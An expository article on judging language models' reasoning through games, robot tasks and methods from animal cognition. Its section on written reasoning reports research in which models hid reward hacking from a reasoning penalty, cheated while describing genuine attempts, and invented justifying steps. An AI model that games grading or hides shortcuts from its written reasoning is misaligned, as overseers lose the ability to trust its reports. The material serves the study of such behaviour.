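# Testing the reasoning of language models with games and robot tasks instead of words

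## What it means to test a language model without words

In a non-linguistic test, a language model acts in a game, a simulated laboratory or a robot body, and is scored on what happens there rather than on the wording of its replies. Researchers use such tests because a model's writing reflects a mix of skill with words, recall of training text and reasoning, which are hard for an outside observer to separate. A language model still produces only text, so any account of these tests has to begin with how that text is turned into a move.

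### From text to action

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, tuned on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "the kettle began to", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, high for "boil" and close to zero for "Tuesday". A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to turn this into a chatbot. An opening passage sets the scene for a dialogue, like the script of a play, and a program alternates the model's text with the user's. Developers now also train models much further. Many current models take images as well as text, and many write out their working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer.

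A model by itself replies to one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write "press the left key" but can't press it. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) calls the software that makes up for these limits a harness. In the broad sense, a harness is everything in the system except the model. The model and harness together make an agent. Researchers took the word "agent" from reinforcement learning, the branch of computing that studies learning from reward. In that field, an agent is anything that receives an observation of its surroundings, called the environment, and responds with an action. The action changes the environment, and the agent observes the result and acts again.

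If the environment is a maze, the harness puts the current view and whatever it has kept from earlier turns into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model writes a reply, perhaps several paragraphs about walls and dead ends, ending with the word "left". The harness picks out that word and passes it to the maze program, which moves the player one square and sends back a new view.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) writes the same loop in symbols. The full history of observations and actions is *h*. A function *ψ* cuts or summarises *h* to fit the model's context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. The model then generates a reply *y*, token by token. The probability of each token depends on *ψ(h)* and on the tokens already written, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of these probabilities. A fixed rule *ξ*, the parser, then extracts the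 command *a = ξ(y)*. The environment receives only *a*, not *y*, so the paragraphs about dead ends have no effect on the maze.

Only the part that generates *y* is the model. Both *ψ* and *ξ* belong to the harness, and if the harness cuts the first ten moves from a player's history, the player may well enter the same dead end twice. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

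### Inferring an ability from behaviour

When researchers test cognition, they infer planning, memory or the learning of a rule from a player's behaviour. A player that fetches the key before walking to a locked door, on its first attempt, may be planning, but researchers need enough behaviour of this kind to infer that it is. Social scientists call such an ability a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly.

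A program's behaviour can reveal only so much about the rule that produced it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to an untried number. That program used only 1,000 units of storage, and a language model is vastly bigger. In practice, experimenters list the other things that could have produced a model's behaviour and design the test to rule out as many as they can, rather than trying to find the rule inside.

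A confound is something other than the ability being tested that also changes the result. Psychologists measure working memory with the n-back task, in which a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. An earlier study gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and interpreted the drop in its scores when *n* was two or three as a sign of a human-like memory limit. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) examined a range of other models and traced their poor scores at least partly to a failure to understand the task properly or to keep to it as the series went on.

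Formatting is a more common confound. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and found that about a fifth require an output format that can itself be difficult. In a game, a model might find the right move but write it in a form the parser cannot read. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, which helps to distinguish formatting errors from failure at the task.

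Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Confounds reduce it, but a test without confounds can still cover too little of the ability. The AIME, an American mathematics exam that many developers use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. As Bean and colleagues point out, a model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A score that is good evidence of skill at AIME problems is therefore weaker evidence of mathematical ability, which is usually what people want to know.

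Psychologists check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure with a method that goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If three games all require planning, a model that does well at one should tend to do well at the other two, and the ranking of models on these games should not simply repeat their ranking on a general-knowledge quiz. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

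Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. One example involves the ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Models usually receive these grids as text, with an arbitrary number for each colour. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, reports that the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 with a prompt that neither named the puzzles nor explained the numbers. The model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. It most likely learned this code from training data that contained many ARC puzzles.

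A model can also draw an answer from its training data without having seen the exact question. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell borrows the term "approximate retrieval" for cases where a model pieces together an answer from similar questions and answers in that data, without the general ability the test was meant to measure. Keeping test questions secret helps little if they closely resemble published ones. This is the main reason designers invent games and tasks that resemble nothing already in circulation.

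### Three places where language can enter

A test can involve language in the task and its instructions, in the scored answer, and in the model's own working. Calling the test non-linguistic doesn't specify which of these the designer has removed language from.

A test designer can replace an arithmetic word problem, which is entirely language, with a picture or a grid. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, went further than most and banned letters, numbers, recognisable objects and even conventions such as green for "go". The model still receives a short English prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It also receives each view of the game as text, where a human player would see a screen. According to *Game Schema*, a page of ARC Prize's technical documentation, this text is in JSON, a data format, with a number from 0 to 15 for each cell. In effect, the designers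 have removed any hint in words about the rules. Robot tests often keep more language, since somebody has to tell the model which object goes where.

Removing language from the scored answer is easier and more thorough. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end the conversation by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A program can check the database and ignore what the agent wrote. The corresponding check in a game is whether the player reached the end of the level, and in a robot task it is where the plate ended up.

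Most tests called non-linguistic do not stop a model from using language to work out its answer. The rules of *ARC-AGI-3* count only the moves that affect the game, so a model can write pages of English between two key presses without lowering its score. Reading those pages would not settle how the model arrived at its move. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that a chain of thought is itself generated text, not a direct readout of what goes on in the network, and that the path it describes can be a fabrication. An experimenter can sometimes switch off the written working, but the model will still give its move as tokens, and it still learned most of what it can do from text. A good score on a wordless game can therefore establish that the model's reasoning led to moves that worked, but not that the model reasoned without language.

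Intelligence tests for humans have a similar problem. In Raven's matrices, a classic "non-verbal" test, a person sees a grid of geometric figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*, a review, calls the test "also highly verbal" because people sort the figures into categories that have names. One solver, thinking aloud, listed the diamond, the square and the triangle, then the direction of the lines inside them. But people may not need these names to solve the puzzles. *Inner Speech*, a review of research on the voice in the head, reports an experiment in which people solved matrix problems while repeating numbers, which keeps the inner voice busy. This did not hurt their performance, but counting backwards, which also takes up general attention,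 did. So, at least for this kind of puzzle, people's reasoning does not seem to depend much on words. Researchers could test whether the same is true of language models by interfering with what a model writes and checking whether it plays worse.

### From typed conversation to games and robots

The idea of judging a machine by its words comes from the same 1950 paper by Turing. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing chose typing to separate intellectual from physical capacities. The hidden players may boast of their strength or heroism, he wrote, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".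 Even the chess problem in his sample dialogue is typed and gets a typed reply. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. At the end of the paper, though, he asked where work on such machines should begin, and suggested either starting with an abstract activity such as chess or giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English as one would teach a child. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

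Scientists who study animals and infants can't interview their subjects, so they judge them by what they do. In one experiment, babies as young as six months watch one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it back down. The experimenter then notes whether the baby reaches for the helper or the pusher. Most of the skill is in designing controls, which are extra versions of an experiment that test for a less interesting explanation of the same behaviour. In a lecture at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, Mitchell urged AI researchers to adopt these methods.

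Games were used to measure machine skill long before language models existed, but the programs that mastered chess and Go were specialized. Once a general-purpose model could write fluently on almost anything, researchers could no longer learn much from fluent conversation, and they began to test what else the same model could do. ARC began in 2019 with static puzzles, and its third edition, in 2026, turned them into games whose rules the player can discover only by acting. Researchers also returned to robots during these years. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* cites work from 2022 in which a language model chose among skills that a robot already had, and work from 2023 in which a model wrote the robot's control programs. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected general chat models to simulated arms and legged robots and to one real four-legged robot. Because the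 standard control problems appear so often in training data, they also built a new one, modelled on a pinball machine.

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things and watching how the grid changes.

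In one of Berman and colleagues' robot tasks, a model controls a simulated arm in a kitchen and receives the instruction "put the plate on the stove". The model specifies one hand movement at a time, as seven numbers. After each movement, it gets new images of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the plate's coordinates.

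## Why a model's words are weak evidence of its reasoning

Fluent writing can make a language model look more able than it is, and having to answer in words can hide an ability it has. People who build wordless tests usually worry about the first problem, but the second matters just as much when interpreting a low score.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could write fluent text that had little meaning. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) quotes its continuation of the phrase "The meaning of life is". The model called the meaning of life something simple, then added, "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". The verbs agree with their subjects and the clauses fit together, so on a quick reading this passes for somebody's opinion. But the text names no characteristics, and it is hard to say what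 "everything about being with people" could mean. Current models rarely write anything so empty, which probably makes their mistakes harder to catch, because the sentences around a mistake make sense.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the second problem with an experiment by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank on whether models know that a verb must agree with its subject. In one version, the experimenters give the model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, to be answered with 1 or 2. In the other, they ask no question, but compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences and count it as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. Models often did better on the direct comparison. A model can therefore handle agreement correctly and still fail a question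 about it, because the question also requires it to judge the sentences explicitly and answer with a digit.

### Language and thought in people

Until recently, every fluent sentence came from a person, so people had good reason to treat sentences as a sign of thought. Mahowald and colleagues name two fallacies that come from this habit. One is to assume that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. The other is to conclude from a model's poor reasoning that studying it reveals little about human language, as some critics did when they pointed to models' gaps in common sense.

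Mahowald and colleagues separate language from thought by distinguishing two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. An English speaker knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on abilities that are not specific to language, such as reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. Producing the sentence "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" requires knowing a fact about the law and comparing two numbers, as well as grammar.

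The distinction between language and reasoning comes from research on the brain. In a typical experiment, researchers scan people's brains during a language task and a mathematics task, and check whether the same areas are active in both. A network in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer programs or think about what somebody else believes. Evidence also comes from aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. People with the severe form, global aphasia, can neither produce nor understand more than a few words, yet some can play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

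The aphasia cases show that thought can survive without language, but the worry about chatbots is the reverse, that they have language without much thought. The scans are more helpful here because if two abilities depend on different machinery, either could in principle occur without the other. Neither result is about language models, though. A model is a single network that learned both its grammar and its facts from text, and Mahowald and colleagues accept that it can pick up non-linguistic abilities this way, because people put so much of what they know into writing. In April 2024 they judged that models had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. That judgement is out of date for current models, but the distinction is still useful because experimenters can ask which of the two competences a given success or failure depends on.

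Reasoning is harder to test separately from language in a model than in a person. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models: The Need for Nuance in Current Debates* that a researcher can ask a person with aphasia to compose music, which tests thought without language. Researchers can test a text-only model only through words, so a correct answer might come from reasoning about the situation or from some connection between the wording of the question and the wording of the answer.

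In one test for children, an experimenter shows a child a Smarties box that turns out to hold a pencil, then asks what a friend who has never seen inside would expect to find. The child has to keep the friend's false belief separate from its own true one. Adults know from experience what that conflict is like, so they have some idea of what the test measures in a child, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a language model. Children's results also depend on how the experimenter phrases the question, and psychologists often give separate tests of language and memory to control for this.

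van Dijk and colleagues do not conclude that models have no thought, only that these tests cannot yet settle the matter. They suggest rewording test items and sampling several answers to each. The objection has also lost some of its force since 2023, because many models now take images and can act through commands, which gives researchers something closer to the chessboard in front of a person with aphasia. It has not gone away, since the model still produces its moves as text.

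### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction without relying on a human notion of knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, and one who panics performs badly despite knowing the material.

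Psychologists who study humans guard against both mistakes, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models almost always guard against only one. When a model succeeds, these researchers look for a trick that could explain the success, but when it fails, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. The two philosophers call this difference in treatment anthropocentric bias if it has no justification, because it uses human standards where nobody has shown that they apply. They think the bias began with a reasonable wish to avoid the opposite error of seeing human qualities in a machine that lacks them.

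Comparisons between humans and models are sometimes unfair. In one study, humans did better than models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the humans or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the humans had seen.

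A model can also fail because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can refine its internal state for a variable number of rounds before it produces a word. It received a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars and has to get larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", but with more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The network and the question were the same both times, and the model wrote no working.

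A defender of a model could use this argument to blame every failure on a side issue. Millière and Rathkopf say an extra demand counts as a side issue only if it lowers the score and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. An experimenter can check the first condition by removing the demand and testing again, as Lampinen did, but people can disagree about the second. For example, models did as well as people or better on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but their scores fell when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used an alphabet in a scrambled order. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. The scores can't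 settle whether counting is a side issue here or part of the analogy, because that depends on what one means by analogy.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe a second form of the bias, in which a critic dismisses a model's correct solution because the model reached it by a method humans do not use. They argue that a network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if the procedure is nothing like the one people learn at school. A network that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum that was not in the table. On this view, tests should measure how far an ability extends to new cases.

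### One rule in two wordings

Jiang and Zhai (2026) built a test on this idea in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They cite an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logical reasoning benchmarks when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning.

The paper's own task is very simple. A program puts *n* people in a line and describes the line in *n* − 1 sentences about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order. The model then answers a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The program also writes a second version in which it reverses some sentences ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles them all. The line, the question and the correct answer stay the same. The length *n* doubles from 4 to 1,024, with 200 pairs of prompts at each length, and "yes" is correct half the time. A model meets the condition for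 competence only if it answers both versions correctly at every length.

For each length, let *R* be the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, *D* the share in which it gets both wrong, and *U* the share in which it gets exactly one right. These add up to 1, and average accuracy is *R* + *U*/2. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would average 50% accuracy but get both versions right only 25% of the time.

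With four people, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs. With 1,024 people, it was right on 77.5% of the original prompts but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. In 32.7% of pairs, its success depended on the wording. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original prompts from 93.1% to 70.9% over all lengths, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time. The same change raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, from 81.4% to 86.2%.

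Those models answered with little or no written working. Jiang and Zhai also ran a newer model, GPT-5.4, at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering.

| Length of line | Reasoning effort | Correct, original wording | Correct, second wording | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 | none | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| 4 to 1,024 | low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
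| 4 to 1,024 | high | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 2,048 | none | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| 2,048 | high | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

This table shows both kinds of error. Testing GPT-5.4 without reasoning would have badly underestimated it, since it was almost perfect on the same prompts with reasoning. Testing it at high effort on the original wording, even on prompts with 2,048 people, would have overestimated it, because it got only 65.0% of the second versions right. The program also presented the longest prompts differently from the others, so length may not fully explain that drop.

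Jiang and Zhai also trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on examples that used pairs of words other than "in front of" and "behind". It reached 100% on the pairs it was trained on, but on "in front of" and "behind" it gave the same answer to both versions about as often as before. A second method, which rewarded correct answers and agreement between versions, produced gains that carried over to new words but faded on long lines.

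The study is better evidence about reliability than about step-by-step reasoning. The person at the end of the line appears in only one sentence, so a solver can find that sentence and ignore the other thousand. A correct answer doesn't show that the model followed the whole chain, and a wrong answer may only mean that it couldn't find that sentence in a very long text. The models were also some way behind the strongest of late 2026, so the percentages will soon be out of date, though the method of asking the same thing twice should stay useful for longer.

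### Whether written working shows the reasoning

An answer alone gives little evidence of how a model reached it, so the natural next step is to read the model's written working. Researchers call this working faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and they have found several ways to check this without assuming the text is accurate.

The simplest test is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A more direct method is to trace the computation inside the network. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which the model had received an answer in advance and made up plausible steps leading to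 it, with no sign of this in the text.

Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step (a 2 might become a 7), deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the answer depended on the written steps, the false step should lead to a wrong answer. With Google's Gemma-2-9B on school mathematics problems, this happened in only 3.9% of cases. In 94.5%, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. On a set of hard reasoning problems, the false step led to a wrong answer in 40.9% of cases.

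Part of that difference could come from the kind of error, since only the school problems had altered numbers. So Jia and Mu also altered numbers in hard arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of the answers were wrong. The difficulty of the task for the model mattered much more than the type of error. A right answer after a false step shows that the answer did not depend on that step, however convincing the step looked. The model may still have reasoned by working the problem out again from the question. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for larger ones.

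Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its written reasoning. The first used a probe, a small program trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. In the third, another language model read the text so far and identified the answer, if any, that the reasoning had settled on.

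On easier questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answer were right long before the text gave any sign of a conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answer and the text reader improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy improved, where zero would mean that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was smaller, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easy questions, with similar accuracy. Some of the written reasoning was not for show, since passages of backtracking or sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probe also found a large change.

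Probes can mislead too. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, just before it wrote the name of a wrong candidate while working towards the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. So a probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next word. Han and colleagues got the opposite result with another model and another set of questions, and could not tell which difference was responsible. Boppana and colleagues' evidence for early answers is stronger than a probe alone would provide, because their second method made the model answer.

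*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for tests in which a model acts. It studied how models choose whether to call an outside tool. In some cases, a probe could predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the internal activity that the probe had picked out reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. When a model playing a game explains why it went left, it could likewise be justifying a choice it made before it began to reason in words.

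Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the model's written reasoning was accidentally exposed to a penalty for exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

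During that run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was cheating less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from grading, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The reasoning was still somewhat useful as evidence, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run.

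A training penalty can make a model's stated reasoning misleading even if the penalty doesn't target shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a standard penalty that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier version. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem.

Some evidence also supports reading a model's written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This fits the results on hard problems from Jia and Mu and from Boppana and colleagues. Written reasoning is therefore most informative when the model could not have done the task without it, but a reader who sees only the text often can't tell whether the model needed it.

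### Written answers that a computer can check

Some of what a language model writes can be checked. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This text from a language model is about as strong as evidence of mathematical ability gets, so a model's words cannot be weak evidence just because they are words.

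A check of this kind depends only on whether every step of the proof is valid, not on how well it is written. No human or model has to judge whether the argument sounds right, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A model can get half of the ordering questions right by guessing, but it can't guess a long valid proof. It also can't have recalled the proof from its training data, because no proof existed before.

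The model could still have recalled many of the proof's parts, and the checker cannot distinguish a new idea from one the model took from the literature. The finished proof also does not show how much a mathematician guided the model or how many attempts failed first, and it may not resemble how the model found it. The ordering questions have a simpler version of the same weakness. A program can grade every answer correctly, but the grades do not show whether the model followed the line or used the shortcut.

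Checking also fails to detect an ability that a model cannot express in the required form. A model with the right idea for a proof but a poor command of Lean would fail, much as a model that uses grammatical agreement correctly can fail a question about grammar. A checker also needs a precise rule for what counts as correct. Mathematics and games have such rules, but nobody has written one for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether a plan is sensible.

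## Tests taken from animal research

Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, owe much of their caution to Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. According to *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, the psychologist Pfungst tested Hans in various settings and found that he was reacting to tiny movements of the people around him, such as a jerk of the head. Hans's owner did not know that he was giving these signals. Hans could answer correctly without doing any arithmetic, as long as the people around him knew the answer.

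Psychologists have since built apparatus that minimizes contact between animal and experimenter, but not everyone takes such precautions. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained about reviewing papers in which the person who set up the choices also watched the animal choose.

Researchers also often make the opposite mistake, concluding that a subject lacks an ability when it failed the test for another reason. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) give the example of dogs in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, and early researchers concluded that they cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracts dogs and they follow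 it. On several other measures, they do seem to keep track of hidden objects. Language models had a similar problem with long sums. A common number such as "100" can be a single token, which makes these sums harder, and models did much better when researchers reduced this problem.

### Five principles and a case study

In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) draw five principles for testing language models from animal research. One is that researchers should design controls as if they wanted to prove themselves wrong. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees learned to match pictures to a sample with more than 90% accuracy, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose, not the general idea of a match.

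Researchers should also vary the material. Pigeons given a similar matching task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when there were up to 768. Two psychologists testing whether macaques could tell numbers of items apart needed seven sets of pictures, because preventing one shortcut, such as comparing the total dark area, tended to create another.

The third principle is to study how a subject fails as well as how often, and to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The fourth is to distinguish behaviour from the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats bring their pups injured prey to practise on, and biologists call this "functional" teaching because nobody knows whether the adults are aware of what the pups know. Finally, a test should suit its subject, since, as Rane and colleagues point out, nobody should judge a fish by its ability to ride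 a bike.

The case study in *Position* tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C". In the first experiment, the prompt linked seven items in a chain of comparisons, and the model then answered questions about every possible pair. It was right 97% of the time when the items were animals in order of size and 92% of the time when they were random strings of characters. When the prompt ranked the animals in the wrong order, so that a mouse might be bigger than an elephant, accuracy fell to 78%.

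The second experiment removed the comparisons. On each trial the model saw two words, chose one and learned only whether its choice was correct. The experimenters had arranged seven words in an order, but in training the model saw only neighbouring pairs, with A correct against B, B against C, and so on up to G. It learned each pair within three to five trials. Then it had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F. Each had been correct in one training pair and wrong in another, so remembering which words had earned rewards would not help. The model got 40% right, which is roughly chance.

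Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. The reversed animals are good evidence that its answers depended partly on what it already knew about animals. The second experiment is harder to interpret. Feedback on separate pairs doesn't tell a player that all the words belong to one order, so the model may have failed because it didn't look for an order, not because it couldn't reason about one. The same doubt applies to animals. Psychologists have explained animals' success on this task both with rules about order and with simple associations, and they still disagree about how much associations alone can explain.

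### A ball that rolls behind a wall

Object permanence is the understanding that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. Even young chicks have some of it. The review *Thinking chickens* reports that chicks can choose the screen that a red ball disappeared behind, if they have imprinted on the ball and treat it as a companion.

In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt this experiment in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D laboratory. The program holds the player still while a ball rolls from the centre of an arena to one side and disappears behind a wall. The player must then fetch the ball. In the control version, the ball rolls the same way but stays visible. A player that passes the control but fails the test can steer well enough, so its failure probably has to do with the ball being hidden.

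A player could pass the test without object permanence by going to the place where it last saw the ball and searching from there. This requires remembering the place, but not understanding that the ball still exists. So in some versions, the lights go out while the ball is still in the middle of the arena, and when they come back on, the ball is behind a wall. Going to where the ball was last seen no longer helps. The player has to work out where it went from the direction it was rolling, or from the fact that only one wall is big enough to hide it.

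This version has its own loophole, since a player that always looked behind the biggest wall would often succeed. So the experimenters added tasks in which a ball drops into one of several identical holes in the floor. These tasks have no walls to choose between, although a player could succeed by going to where it last saw the ball. Neither shortcut is enough for both kinds of task.

The experimenters also wrote a simple program that approaches any ball it can see, avoids danger and steers around walls, but remembers nothing. They compared it with random players, 30 children aged four to seven, and agents trained by reinforcement learning, including a Dreamer 3 agent trained only on basic tasks and versions with the ball visible.

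| Player | Rolling ball, visible | Rolling ball, hidden | Ball in a hole, visible | Ball in a hole, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 7.2% | 3.1% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Program without memory | 68.4% | 48.6% | 58.0% | 3.9% |
| Dreamer 3 | 40.6% | 21.4% | 70.4% | 5.7% |
| Children | 70.8% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 69.2% |

The program without memory got almost half of the hidden rolling balls, presumably because it steered around walls until a ball came into view. That score alone would wrongly suggest some object permanence, which its designers had made sure it lacked. Comparing the results with those on the control and the other task corrects this mistake. Dreamer 3 was as good as the children at reaching a ball in a hole when it could see the ball, but hardly better than random players once the ball was out of sight. The children did about equally well in both cases.

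### Animal-AI and its 900 tasks

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes Animal-AI, a square arena 40 units across with a player one unit wide. Experimenters fill the arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks. Green and yellow balls stand for food and add to the score, while red balls and red patches of floor end the task. The score falls over time, so a quicker player scores higher. The experimenter sets a passing score for each task.

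The Animal-AI testbed has 300 tests, nearly all from animal research, with three variants of each. These 900 tasks form ten levels. On the first four, the player has to reach food, choose the best of several rewards, get around obstacles and avoid danger. Level 5 requires working out where food must be from where it is not, and level 6 repeats earlier tasks in different colours. On level 7, the lights go out from time to time. Level 8 tests memory for hidden objects, level 9 tests understanding of number, and level 10 requires using tools, such as a block the player can push.

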